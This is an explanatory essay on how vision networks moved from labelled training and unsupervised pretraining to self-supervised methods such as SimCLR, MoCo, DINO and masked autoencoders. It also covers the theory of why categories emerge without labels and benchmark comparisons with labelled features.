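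The initial random weights were also too small. A common rule drew each weight uniformly from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the layer below. These weights have a variance of 1/(3n), and each unit adds up n weighted inputs, so the variance of the signal drops to about a third at each layer, as long as the units behave roughly linearly. After five layers it is about 1/243 of its original value. Gradients shrink in the same way as they pass back through the layers. Glorot and Bengio proposed drawing the weights from between −√6/√(n + m) and √6/√(n + m), where m is the number of units in the layer above. If every layer has 1,000 units, this only widens the range from ±0.032 to ±0.055, but it keeps the variance constant from layer to layer. Networks that started with these weights converged substantially faster.

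AlexNet's initial weights came from ordinary Gaussian noise, not this formula. Its designers changed the units instead, using rectified ones. A rectified unit outputs max(0, x), where x is the weighted sum of its inputs, so a positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes 0. The slope is exactly 1 for any positive sum, so the gradient passes through an active unit without shrinking.

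In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) tested whether networks with rectified units still needed unsupervised pretraining. They trained networks with rectified units and networks with hyperbolic tangent (tanh) units, each with and without pretraining. Tanh is an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1.

| Test error | Labelled training images | Tanh, pretrained | Tanh, not pretrained | Rectified, pretrained | Rectified, not pretrained |
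|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 50,000 | 1.16% | 1.57% | 1.20% | 1.43% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50.79% | 52.62% | 49.96% | 50.86% |
| Toys on cluttered backgrounds (NORB) | 233,000 | 17.66% | 19.29% | 16.46% | 16.40% |
| Distorted characters (NISTP) | 82 million | 35.89% | 36.46% | 32.86% | 32.64% |

Pretraining lowered the error of the tanh networks on all four data sets, but it helped the rectified networks only on the two smaller ones. On the two larger sets, the rectified networks did very slightly better without it. Rectified units thus removed most of the optimization problem, though pretraining still helped somewhat when there were fewer labels. The finding also held in speech recognition, where Tóth, in *Phone Recognition with Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, matched the accuracy of pretrained deep networks by using rectified units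 without pretraining.

### Keeping it from memorizing

AlexNet had 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million pictures, or about 50 weights per picture. Its designers noted on their slides that it "overfits a lot". One of their remedies was to make more training pictures by cutting random 224 × 224 pixel patches from each 256 × 256 pixel picture and mirroring some of them left to right, so the network rarely trained on exactly the same pixels twice.

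Another was dropout, which Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. For each training example, the program switches off each unit in certain layers with a probability of one half. A unit therefore can't rely on any particular other unit to correct its mistakes, and has to learn a feature that is useful alongside many different combinations of units. At test time the program keeps all the units on and halves their outgoing weights, because about twice as many units are active as in training.

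On an earlier set of 1,000 ImageNet categories, a single convolutional network's first guess was wrong 48.6% of the time without dropout and 42.4% with it. The best published result, which used hand-designed features, was 45.7%, so the network beat it only with dropout.

Tests on handwritten digits allow a direct comparison between dropout and pretraining. The best published result for an ordinary network without pretraining or other aids was 160 errors on 10,000 digits. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 110 by dropping out both units and pixels. A pretrained deep belief network made 118 errors after conventional fine-tuning and about 92 after fine-tuning with dropout. On this task, dropout therefore helped roughly as much as pretraining, but the two together did better than either alone.

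Graphics processors made it practical to train a large network on over a million labelled pictures for long enough to benefit from all this. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review, noted that researchers found little or no gain from layer-by-layer pretraining under these conditions. It interpreted pretraining as a prior, an initial assumption that matters less as evidence accumulates. On this view, a network with 1,000 labelled pictures needs the assumption that features which explain the pixels will also help to name the object, but with a million it can learn most of what it needs from the labels.

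The review also raised the question of why nobody had discovered this earlier. Part of the answer is probably that the ingredients work best together. A large network without dropout would overfit, and one with dropout takes a long time to train without fast processors. AlexNet combined them all, so its win does not show how much each contributed.

### What reconstruction rewards

These improvements made pretraining less necessary, but they do not explain why adding an unsupervised stage brought little further benefit. Part of the problem was the objective. Suppose an autoencoder is trained on photographs of 100 × 100 pixels, in which the background covers 9,000 pixels. If the brightness of the background typically differs from the average by 0.2 per pixel, leaving it out of the code adds 9,000 × 0.2² = 360 to the squared error. If the difference between a cat's pointed ears and a dog's drooping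 ones changes 50 pixels by 0.5 each, leaving that out adds 50 × 0.5² = 12.5. An autoencoder with room for only one of these two numbers will have a much lower error if it keeps the brightness, whereas training with the labels "cat" and "dog" would favour the ears.

*From neural PCA to deep unsupervised learning* (2014) argued that most unsupervised methods were incompatible with supervised learning because they were designed to represent as much information about the picture as possible, while supervised training is meant to filter out whatever is irrelevant to the task. The paper proposed a network in which the labels select the relevant features and the unsupervised part then looks for others related to them.

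*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) tested the idea by splitting images into components that account for much of the variation in pixel values and components that account for little, then training a classifier on each part separately. The high-variance part looks much like the original picture, but the low-variance part is more useful for recognizing the object. Autoencoders learned the high-variance part first and the low-variance part last, if training went on long enough. This explains why their features keep improving for recognition long after the reconstructions look good to a person.

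Recent reviews still make this criticism. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, says pixel reconstruction wastes capacity on details like textures, lighting and background clutter. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026), a review of self-supervised learning, says more cautiously that reconstruction "may bias learning toward low-level details".

The caution is justified, because predicting pixels does not always produce poor features. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) reports that a modern network trained only to predict pixels can compete with methods that don't predict them. Such networks fill in large missing parts of pictures, so copying the visible brightness is not enough. The 2024 experiments also found that how designers corrupt the input strongly affects whether the features are useful. The case against pixel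 prediction is therefore strongest for plain reconstruction of the whole picture, which most pretraining used before 2012.

### Where labels were scarce

Supporters of unsupervised learning conceded that it was no longer necessary for the best results, but argued that it was still useful. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that pretraining still made networks train faster and perform better on new examples, even alongside the newer techniques. *How far can we go without convolution* (2015) found that pretraining with autoencoders had a strong effect in networks without convolutional layers. Such networks have no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, so they have more to learn from unlabelled pictures.

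The best argument for unsupervised pretraining concerned tasks with few labels. In *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014) pretrained a convolutional network with rectified units on 50,000 small photographs without using their labels, then fine-tuned it with different numbers of labelled examples. With 100 labelled pictures in each of ten categories, pretraining alone raised accuracy by 4.09 points over a baseline of 44.3%. Altering the pictures alone added 2.67 points, and dropout alone added 0.59. All three together added 15.86 points, more than twice the sum of their separate effects.

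Pretraining's advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. With all 50,000 labels, pretraining reduced accuracy by 0.67 points, but it raised accuracy by 0.91 points in a separate comparison where both networks also trained on slightly shifted copies of the pictures. Paine and colleagues attributed the pattern to the ratio of unlabelled to labelled pictures. However, they kept the number of unlabelled pictures fixed, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of having fewer labels.

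They then tried STL-10, a data set designed for unsupervised learning, with 100,000 unlabelled pictures and 1,000 labelled ones in each training run. Pretraining added 3.87 points. When they also varied the colours of the labelled pictures during training, the benefit fell to 1.69 points. Unlabelled pictures therefore helped when labels were scarce, but simple changes to the labelled pictures could provide some of the same benefit.

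### Features from someone else's labels

A task with few labels of its own could also use features learned from labels on another task. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2014) took this approach with R-CNN, an object detection system described in *Rich Feature Hierarchies for Accurate Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation*. Object detection means drawing a box around each object as well as naming it. People had to draw the training boxes by hand, so detection data sets were much smaller than ImageNet. PASCAL VOC, the standard benchmark, covered 20 categories and had only thousands of training pictures.

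Girshick and his co-authors first trained a network like AlexNet to classify ImageNet pictures. For each PASCAL picture, a separate program then proposed about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. They stretched or squeezed each region to the network's input size, fine-tuned the network on these regions, and trained a linear classifier for each category on the resulting features. R-CNN reached a mean average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the categories) of 53.3% on the 2012 version of the benchmark, a relative improvement of more than 30% over the previous best.

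The features transferred because the two tasks had much in common. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than 100 breeds of dog, along with many vehicles, tools and pieces of furniture. To tell them apart, a network needs features for things like fur, ears and wheels that work across changes in position and lighting. The same features are useful for finding a sheep or a bus in a street scene. Many of the categories also overlapped, since PASCAL's include dogs, cats, birds, buses and sofas, all of which appear in ImageNet. The network had in effect already trained on many labelled examples of what it was supposed to find.

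R-CNN weakened the case for unsupervised pretraining when labels were scarce, because it showed that a researcher with a few thousand labelled pictures could start from ImageNet features instead. But training on ImageNet had given the network both over a million additional pictures and their labels, so it was unclear how much each contributed. The same uncertainty applies to AlexNet's gain from extra data in the 2012 contest, since those pictures were labelled too. Perhaps most of the benefit came from the pictures, and existing unsupervised methods were bad at extracting it.

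Alexei Efros and Jitendra Malik, computer vision researchers at Berkeley, made a bet related to this question in 2014. The direct test would be to pretrain the same network on the same ImageNet pictures with and without labels, then fine-tune both versions for detection. A fair test would need a better label-free objective than plain pixel reconstruction, and competitive ones arrived only later.

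## How do current methods learn categories from unlabelled images?

Efros helped design one of the new objectives. The year after the bet, *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015) replaced pixel reconstruction with a multiple-choice question about where one piece of a picture lies relative to another. Later methods also made a question and its answer from an unlabelled picture, but used different questions.

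### Where does this patch belong?

A program picks a random patch of 96 × 96 pixels from a photograph, then one of the eight patches around it. A neural network receives the pixels of both patches but not their positions, and outputs a probability for each of the eight arrangements. Training raises the probability of the correct arrangement. If one patch shows a cat's eye and the other the tip of an ear, a network with features for eyes and ears can place the ear above the eye.

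The two patches pass through separate stacks of layers. The stacks are similar to AlexNet's and have identical weights, and only the last few layers combine their outputs. The network therefore has to do most of its recognition on each patch separately. After training, researchers can use a single stack as a general feature detector.

Doersch and colleagues had to block several shortcuts. A line that runs from one patch into the next reveals their arrangement, so they left a gap of about 48 pixels between patches and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels. The network could still use colour distortions from the camera lens. Lenses bend different colours by different amounts, and in some cameras this shrinks the green part of the image slightly towards the centre. The colour fringes in a patch then reveal where in the photograph it came from. To confirm this, they trained a network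 to predict a patch's absolute position. On the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 31% lower than always guessing the centre. Removing the colour difference between green and magenta cut this advantage to about 13%. In the main experiments, they either removed that difference or replaced two of the three colour channels with noise.

Training also stalled at first. The outputs of the upper layers fell to zero, and the network gave each arrangement a probability of one eighth whatever the patches showed. Because the upper layers' outputs no longer depended on their input, the lower layers could not improve. Doersch and colleagues fixed this with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's outputs so that they vary across the examples in a batch.

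A network trained on patch prediction could get stuck giving every patch the same code, even though a better score was possible. Many later methods train a network to give altered copies of a photograph the same code, and a network can do that perfectly by giving every photograph the same code. The codes then carry no information, an outcome researchers call collapse, so each method needs some way to prevent it.

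### Picking out the altered copy

Contrastive learning prevents collapse by requiring the network to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same photograph and dissimilar codes to copies of different photographs. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version called SimCLR. SimCLR takes a batch of photographs, typically 4,096, and makes two altered copies of each by cropping it at random, resizing the crop, distorting its colours and blurring it. A deep convolutional network, the encoder, turns each copy into 2,048 numbers. A small network, the projection head, then reduces these to 128.

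For each copy, the objective compares the 128 numbers with those of its partner and those of the 8,190 copies of other photographs in the batch. Training minimizes

ℓ = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / ( exp(s₊/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) ) ].

Here s₊ is the similarity between the copy and its partner, and sₖ is the similarity between the copy and the k-th of the copies made from other photographs. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two codes, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The fraction inside the logarithm is the partner's share of the total, so the loss is low when the copy is much more similar to its partner than to the other copies. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

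Suppose the network receives a crop of a cat photograph, an altered copy of the same photograph, a photograph of another cat and a photograph of a bus. At a temperature of 0.5, the invented similarities below give the altered copy, the other cat and the bus shares proportional to e^1.6, e^1.2 and e^0.2, or 4.95, 3.32 and 1.22. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) ran SimCLR at this temperature. The lower temperature, 0.07, comes from MoCo, a related method.

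| | Similarity to the cat crop | Share at τ = 0.5 | Share at τ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy of the same photograph | 0.8 | 52% | 94.6% |
| Another cat | 0.6 | 35% | 5.4% |
| Bus | 0.1 | 13% | 0.004% |
| Loss | | 0.65 | 0.06 |

The gradient pushes the crop's code away from each of the other photographs with a force equal to that photograph's share divided by the temperature. Lowering the temperature raises the force from 0.70 to 0.78 for the other cat and reduces it from 0.26 to 0.0006 for the bus. A low temperature thus concentrates training on the "hard negatives", the photographs most easily confused with the right answer. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), an overview of the field, features are significantly worse without a suitable temperature and codes scaled to equal length.

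In this example the hard negative is another cat, so the objective pushes apart two pictures that a person would put in the same category. Any explanation of how categories emerge has to account for this.

This objective penalises collapse. If all four codes were the same, every similarity would be 1, the partner's share would be a third, and the loss would be log 3, or about 1.10, at either temperature. With 8,190 comparisons, the loss would be about 9.

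The alterations matter as much as the formula. Two crops from one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues showed that a simple count of pixel intensities was enough to tell photographs apart. A network trained only on crops can therefore match those from the same photograph almost perfectly without learning anything about objects. Distorting the colours removes this clue. Chen and colleagues found that stronger distortion improved SimCLR's features but slightly harmed a network trained with labels.

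After training, the projection head was discarded and the encoder's output of 2,048 numbers was kept. Training pushes the head to remove information about anything the alterations change, including colour. The encoder's output can still contain that information, which a later task may need.

SimCLR takes its comparison photographs from the current batch, so it works best with very large batches, which need a lot of memory. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, avoided the need for such large batches in MoCo by keeping a queue of codes from recent batches. At each step the program adds the newest codes and removes the oldest. MoCo can therefore make far more comparisons than the batch size, which was 256 in their ImageNet runs.

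The difficulty is that the encoder changes during training, so codes computed at different times may not be comparable. MoCo therefore uses two encoders. Gradient descent trains one of them. The other computes the codes in the queue, and its weights θₖ follow the weights θ_q of the trained encoder slowly:

θₖ ← mθₖ + (1 − m)θ_q.

With m = 0.999, the second encoder moves a thousandth of the way towards the first at each step. It would take about 700 steps to close half of a fixed gap, compared with about 7 at m = 0.9. He and colleagues found that the slower setting worked much better and copying the trained encoder outright gave poor results.

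Batch normalization, which had made patch prediction work, created a shortcut here. It rescales the outputs for each picture in a way that depends on the other pictures processed with it, and the network appeared to use this to match a copy with its partner without recognizing anything. Kaiming He and colleagues shuffled the pictures among processors so that a copy and its partner were never in the same group.

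### Sorting photographs into clusters

Clustering methods let the network produce its own labels. Mathilde Caron and colleagues at Facebook introduced one such method, DeepCluster, in 2018. It computes features for all the training photographs and sorts them into thousands of clusters with K-means, the method that Coates, Karpathy and Ng had used to find face features. It then trains the network to predict each photograph's cluster number, which serves as the label would in supervised learning. The improved features produce new clusters, and the cycle repeats.

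The first clusters come from a network with random weights, but they are not entirely arbitrary, because an untrained convolutional network still tends to give similar outputs for similar pixels. Doersch and colleagues had noticed that such a network sometimes matched similar patches reasonably well. Training can build on these weak groupings.

DeepCluster would collapse if it put all the photographs in one cluster, because the label would then be trivial to predict. To prevent this, the program splits a cluster that holds many photographs whenever another becomes empty. It also draws training photographs evenly from the clusters, so that a few large ones can't dominate the training.

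Sorting the whole data set again and again is slow. SwAV, a 2020 method from a team that Caron also led, assigns photographs to clusters one batch at a time. It uses a set of reference codes called prototypes, which it learns along with the network. For each batch, the program makes altered copies of each photograph and assigns each copy to the prototypes it resembles most, while spreading the batch evenly over the prototypes. The network then has to predict one copy's assignment from the features of another copy of the same photograph. With four photographs and two prototypes, for example, each prototype would have to take the equivalent of two photographs. Spreading the batch evenly over shared prototypes stops the network from assigning every photograph to the same one, so SwAV doesn't need to compare photographs directly.

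### Predicting the output of a slower copy

BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2020, uses neither comparison photographs nor clusters. It has two networks, now usually called the student and the teacher, and gives each its own altered copy of the same photograph. The student has an extra part, the predictor, whose output has to match the teacher's code. Training adjusts only the student. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's, as in MoCo.

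BYOL's objective does not rule out collapse, because the error would be zero if the student and teacher both gave a constant code. In practice, training usually avoids this. The student and teacher play different roles, since only the student has a predictor and gradient descent never moves the teacher towards the student. A simpler method called SimSiam works without the slow average as long as it keeps the predictor and blocks the gradient on one side, so these two features seem to matter more than the slow average. Their protection against collapse depends on how training proceeds, whereas contrastive learning has it built into the objective.

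*Visual Pre-Training on Unlabeled Images using Reinforcement Learning* (Ghosh and Levine, 2025) describes contrastive methods as stable but dependent on large batches, and BYOL-type methods as better performing but unstable without careful adjustments.

DINO, a 2021 method from Caron and colleagues, also has a student and a slowly averaged teacher, but both output probabilities over a long list of unnamed categories. The student has to match the teacher's probabilities for a different crop of the same photograph. Some of the student's crops are small, while the teacher sees only large ones. From a crop of a cat's paw, the student may therefore have to predict the probabilities that the teacher produced from a crop showing most of the cat.

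DINO prevents collapse with two operations on the teacher's output, centring and sharpening. Suppose there are only two categories, and the teacher's average scores for them are 5 and 1. The first category would score higher for every photograph. Centring subtracts these averages, so a photograph with scores of 5.2 and 0.9 ends up with 0.2 and −0.1, and one with 4.8 and 1.1 ends up with −0.2 and 0.1. The two photographs now have different top categories, but each top category has a probability of only 57%. Centring alone could let the probabilities become equal for every photograph, which is another form of collapse. Sharpening counters this by dividing the scores by a small number. Dividing by 0.05 raises the top category's probability from 57% to 99.8%. Sharpening alone would make it easier for one category to dominate, so the method needs both.

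### Filling in what is hidden

Masked reconstruction goes back to predicting pixels but makes the task harder. The best-known version is the masked autoencoder, or MAE, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2021. It divides a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches and hides three quarters of them. The encoder, a type of network called a vision transformer, processes only the remaining 49, repeatedly updating each patch's features using those of the others. A smaller decoder receives these features, along with markers for the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the missing pixels. Training minimizes the squared error on the hidden patches. Afterward, researchers keep the encoder and discard the decoder.

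Collapse is not a danger here, because the targets are real pixels that the network can't change. If the encoder gave every photograph the same code, the decoder could at best predict an average picture. But part of the old problem with reconstruction remains, because the network still has to predict details such as the texture of a hidden patch of carpet.

I-JEPA, a joint-embedding predictive architecture that Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2023, predicts features instead of pixels. One encoder computes features from part of an image. A predictor uses those features and the positions of several missing blocks to predict the features that a second encoder computes for those blocks from the whole image. If the second encoder's features leave out the exact texture of a carpet, the predictor does not have to predict it. V-JEPA applies the same idea to video. It hides the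 same region in every frame so that the network can't copy the missing content from the previous frame.

Predicting features brings back the danger of collapse, because the network helps produce its own targets. I-JEPA and V-JEPA use BYOL's remedy, in which a second encoder, whose weights are a slow moving average of the first's, produces the targets, and only the first encoder's output passes through a predictor. Ghosh and Levine object that such an objective may have no fixed solution for training to converge to.

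Another approach is to state directly what a healthy set of codes looks like. Barlow Twins, an earlier method, computes the correlation between each number in one copy's code and each number in the other copy's code, across many photographs. Esser and colleagues give its objective as

Σⱼ (1 − Cⱼⱼ)² + λ Σ Cⱼₗ², with the second sum over j ≠ l.

The first sum is zero when each number in the code agrees between the two copies, and the second is zero when different numbers are uncorrelated. A constant code satisfies the first requirement but fails the second. If a code has two numbers that are always the same, every correlation is 1 or −1, and the objective is 2λ instead of zero. VICReg, a later method, adds a term for the distance between the two codes.

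LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, applies this approach to feature prediction. It requires the codes of all photographs, taken together, to follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. It checks this by projecting the codes onto many random lines and comparing their distribution along each line with a bell curve. Collapsed codes would form a single spike and fail the test, so LeJEPA needs neither a teacher nor a blocked gradient. Balestriero and LeCun also argue that this distribution is the best choice when nobody knows in advance what the features will be used for.

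### Matching patch to patch

Most of these methods give the whole image one code, which holds little information about where things are. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, therefore adds a second objective for individual patches and a loss term that spreads the codes out. DINOv3 adds another loss term because, in long training runs, patch features became less precise about location even as whole-image features improved.

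In *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026) tried to replace this collection with a single principle. Their method, JEM, gives overlapping crops of an image to a student network and a teacher network, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. The crops are aligned to the same grid of patches. For each patch where they overlap, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities over 4,096 unnamed categories. JEM has no separate representation of the whole image. Many of the student's patches are masked, but the method also works without masking.

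JEM has a separate penalty for each of two forms of collapse. To prevent patches from different photographs from all getting the same category, it maximizes the entropy of the average probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual ones. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread. Suppose there are four photographs and four categories. If each photograph gets its own category with certainty, the average is spread evenly and the score is log 4 − 0, or about 1.39. If all four get the same category with certainty, the score is 0 − 0 = 0. If each photograph gets a 25% probability for every category, the score is log 4 − log 4 = 0. The formula therefore penalizes both of the failures that DINO prevents with centring and sharpening.

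This still allows a network to give every patch in a photograph the same category, such as labelling all of a street scene "bus", even the sky. JEM's other penalty compares the similarities between pairs of patches with those in the teacher's layers, some of which still distinguish sky from metal. The student's features must preserve enough information to reproduce those similarities. Seitzer and colleagues report stable training for networks with 300 million to 7 billion weights.

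Ghosh and Levine instead relaxed the requirement that two crops of an image get the same code. In a wedding photograph, one crop may show the dress and another a man in the background. To give both the same code, a network must ignore what distinguishes them. Their method gives the network the second crop's position relative to the first, and trains it to predict what a slowly averaged copy of itself would output for the second crop. The crops can keep different codes, as long as one is predictable from the other. This matters most for pictures without a single central object, such as street scenes and video frames.

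### Why categories appear when nobody names them

Training a network on altered photographs teaches it what it can ignore. Esser and colleagues give an example with two classes of points in a plane, centred at −1 and +1 on the horizontal axis. Each class has a variance of 1 horizontally and 3 vertically. The gap between the centres raises the overall horizontal variance to 2, which is still less than the vertical variance. A linear autoencoder that can keep only one number will therefore keep the vertical position, which is unrelated to the class. A classifier that uses the vertical position does no better than chance, while one that uses the horizontal position is right about 84% of the time.

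If each altered copy of a point keeps its horizontal position but gets a new random height, two copies of the same point can get the same code only if the code ignores height. The designer has then removed the information that obscured the classes, without naming them.

The two-disc demonstration described earlier used VICReg, a self-supervised method. With 1,000 unlabelled points, its codes almost separated the discs. Esser and colleagues also tried training a classifier on the few labelled points, having it label the rest, and retraining it on its own labels, without learning a new representation. The retrained classifier did no better than the original. The unlabelled points therefore helped because VICReg used them to learn a new representation, not merely because they added more examples.

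Ignoring irrelevant details is not enough to ensure that pictures of different cars get similar codes, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Chaos is a Ladder*. A network could give all the copies of each photograph the same code but scatter the codes of different photographs evenly in every direction, regardless of what the photographs show. It would fully meet the objective of contrastive learning, yet a classifier using these codes would do hardly better than chance.

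One explanation is that networks can learn categories because photographs overlap. Two cars may look very different in full, but a crop of one car's wheel can look almost exactly like a crop of the other's. Since a network computes a code from pixels alone, it has to give identical crops identical codes. Training pulls the wheel's code towards the codes for the rest of both cars, so the two cars' codes move closer together. A third car whose headlight looks like the second's can join the group in the same way, even if it has no crop in common with the first.

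HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, turned this idea into a theorem. They imagine a graph with a point for every possible altered copy of every possible photograph. The link between two copies x and x′ has a weight equal to the probability of drawing both from the same photograph. Their version of the contrastive objective is

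L(f) = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²],

where x⁺ is another copy of the same photograph, x⁻ is a copy of a photograph drawn at random, and E stands for an average. They show that minimizing it is equivalent to spectral clustering, an established way of dividing a graph into tightly linked groups.

A toy example with three equally common photographs shows how this works. A random crop of the first shows either a red car door or a wheel, a crop of the second shows either a blue car door or an identical wheel, and a crop of the third shows either a cat's head or its body. If each crop's code has two numbers, one best solution is (1.22, 0) for the red door, the blue door and the wheel, and (0, 1.73) for both parts of the cat. The two doors never appear in the same photograph, but they share a code because each appears in a photograph with the wheel.

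This also answers the worry about hard negatives. The objective pushes the red door away from the blue one because they come from different photographs, but it pushes every pair of photographs apart and pulls only linked copies together. When the code has just two numbers, the arrangement with the lowest loss keeps the linked cars together and separates them from the cat. If the code had three numbers, the third could be 1.22 for the red door, −1.22 for the blue door and zero for everything else. The network would then distinguish the two cars, but a linear classifier could still use the first two numbers to separate cars from cats.

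### What the theorem assumes

HaoChen and colleagues' main result bounds the error of a linear probe that uses the learned codes. It relies on three assumptions. An altered copy has to reveal the category of its photograph, with an error rate of at most α. This means that copies of photographs from different categories rarely coincide. The graph must also have at most m tightly linked groups. More precisely, if someone divides it into m + 1 parts, at least one part must have a fraction ρ or more of its link weight leading outside it. Finally, the network must be capable of computing a code that minimizes the objective. If the code has more than 2m numbers and at least twice as many numbers as there are categories, the error is at most of the order of

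α/ρ²,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

Suppose one altered copy in 10,000 is misleading about its category, so α = 0.0001. If ρ is 0.2, α/ρ² is 0.25%. If the groups are more loosely linked and ρ is 0.02, α/ρ² rises to 25%, and the guarantee is nearly useless. So links within groups must be much stronger than links between categories.

The groups don't have to match the categories exactly. Huskies and French bulldogs may form separate, unlinked groups, and a linear classifier can still combine them under "dog". This helps explain how features learned without labels can serve categories chosen later. The classifier still needs labelled examples to attach names to the groups, and the number it needs is roughly proportional to the length of the code.

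Wang and colleagues reached a similar result for the standard contrastive objective. They assume that altering a photograph never changes its category, that chains of shared copies connect all photographs in a category, and that the network gives all copies of a photograph exactly the same code. Every photograph in a category then gets the same code, and a low contrastive loss guarantees a low classification loss, with a gap that shrinks as the number of comparison photographs grows.

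Experiments by Wang and colleagues support the idea that overlap between altered copies of different images helps a model group images by class. On artificial data with no alterations, the codes of different classes were mixed together. Moderate alterations separated them, but very strong ones mixed them again because copies from different classes then overlapped too. For real photographs, the team measured how often a copy's nearest neighbour came from a different photograph. More aggressive cropping raised this rate before training, and moderate cropping gave the most accurate classifiers.

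During successful training, however, the figure fell to about zero. Copies of a photograph ended up closer to one another than to copies of any other photograph. Real networks therefore group similar photographs but still give them different codes, so they do not reach the limit that the idealized theorem describes, in which a whole category shares one code.

The two theories also differ in which photographs they link. Wang and colleagues build their graph from the training photographs. HaoChen and colleagues say that such a graph would have almost no links, because two photographs in a real data set almost never produce the same altered copy. Their graph covers every photograph that could exist, so a chain of photographs can connect two very different bulldogs even if none of the photographs in between is in the training set. The network must make up for the missing photographs by giving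 similar codes to images with similar pixels. HaoChen and colleagues prove that a limited number of training photographs is enough if the network is not too flexible. But Esser and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the graph of training photographs is close to the graph of all possible ones. They also know of no tight error bounds that follow from this approach.

The assumption about category boundaries can also fail. A tight crop of grass could come from a photograph of a cow or a dog. In medical images, as Esser and colleagues note, cropping can remove the tumour that determines the right label. A shared crop may link two members of the same category or two different categories, depending on the alterations, the photographs and the categories to be recognized.

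## Can features learned without labels replace those learned with labels?

In 2016, features learned without labels could not replace those learned with labels. Pathak, Girshick and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Features by Watching Objects Move*, took versions of AlexNet that several teams had pretrained in different ways and trained each to detect objects in the PASCAL VOC pictures under three conditions. In the first, they fine-tuned every layer. In the second, they froze all the convolutional layers, so the detector had to rely on the features from pretraining. In the third, they supplied only 150 labelled pictures and froze however many layers gave the best result.

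| Pretraining (scores are mean average precision) | All layers fine-tuned | Convolutional layers frozen | 150 labelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet category labels | 56.5% | 52.5% | 20.9% |
| Outlines that people drew around objects, without names | 51.7% | 47.5% | 18.1% |
| Position of one patch relative to another | 49.9% | 33.2% | 10.2% |
| Outlines of moving objects, found by a program | 48.6% | 40.3% | 13.3% |

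Doersch and colleagues' patch prediction came within 7 points of training on ImageNet labels when fine-tuning adjusted every layer, but trailed by 19 points when the convolutional layers were frozen. Pathak and colleagues concluded that its upper layers had become too specialized for the patch task. Their own method, which used motion in videos, did better with frozen layers but still trailed by 12 points. The network trained on hand-drawn outlines never received a category name, yet it came within 5 points of ImageNet labels in all three conditions. Good features for detection therefore didn't depend on category names, though in this case people had to draw a large number of outlines.

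Three years later, He and colleagues directly tested what labels add to detection by comparing MoCo with labelled pretraining on the same ImageNet pictures. Both versions used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that had by then replaced AlexNet as the usual choice. When a predicted box had to overlap the true box by at least half to count as correct, the two versions scored about the same on PASCAL VOC, with 81.5% for MoCo and 81.3% for labelled pretraining. Averaged over a range of stricter thresholds, MoCo led by 55.9% to 53.5%, and pretraining MoCo on about a billion Instagram pictures instead raised its score to 57.2%. The label-free features were about as good as the labelled ones at finding objects and better at placing the box exactly.

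### Naming what is in the picture

Features learned without labels took longer to match those learned with labels at naming objects. The MoCo features that did better at detection did much worse on the linear probe with ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The figures below compare identical networks trained on identical pictures. Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and Efros measured the patch-prediction network, using its best layer, and the later teams reported their own scores.

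| Label-free method | Network | Accuracy without labels | Accuracy with labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch position (2015) | AlexNet | 31.7% | 50.5% | 18.8 |
| MoCo (2019) | ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 76.5% | 15.9 |
| SimCLR (2020) | ResNet-50 | 69.3% | 76.5% | 7.2 |
| SwAV (2020) | ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 76.5% | 1.2 |

These scores are dated, since both networks are small by current standards, but they show that most of the gap between label-free and labelled training closed in about a year. Label-free training was nearly as good on this test but took more computing. SwAV needed 800 passes through the training pictures to reach its score, several times as many as labelled training usually needs.

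The probe's classifier still trains on about 1.3 million labelled pictures, so the probe tests whether the features can be learned without labels, not whether a whole recognition system can be built without them.

### The large runs

Up to 2020, most of these methods trained on ImageNet pictures, which people had collected category by category. SEER, a 2021 Facebook project, instead trained a network with 1.3 billion weights on a billion random Instagram pictures. It reached 84.2% on ImageNet, but only after fine-tuning with labels, which changes the features. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) report in *DINOv2* that a later version with 10 billion weights scored 79.8% on the linear probe. Their own network, about a ninth of that size and trained on 142 million selected pictures, scored 86.5%.

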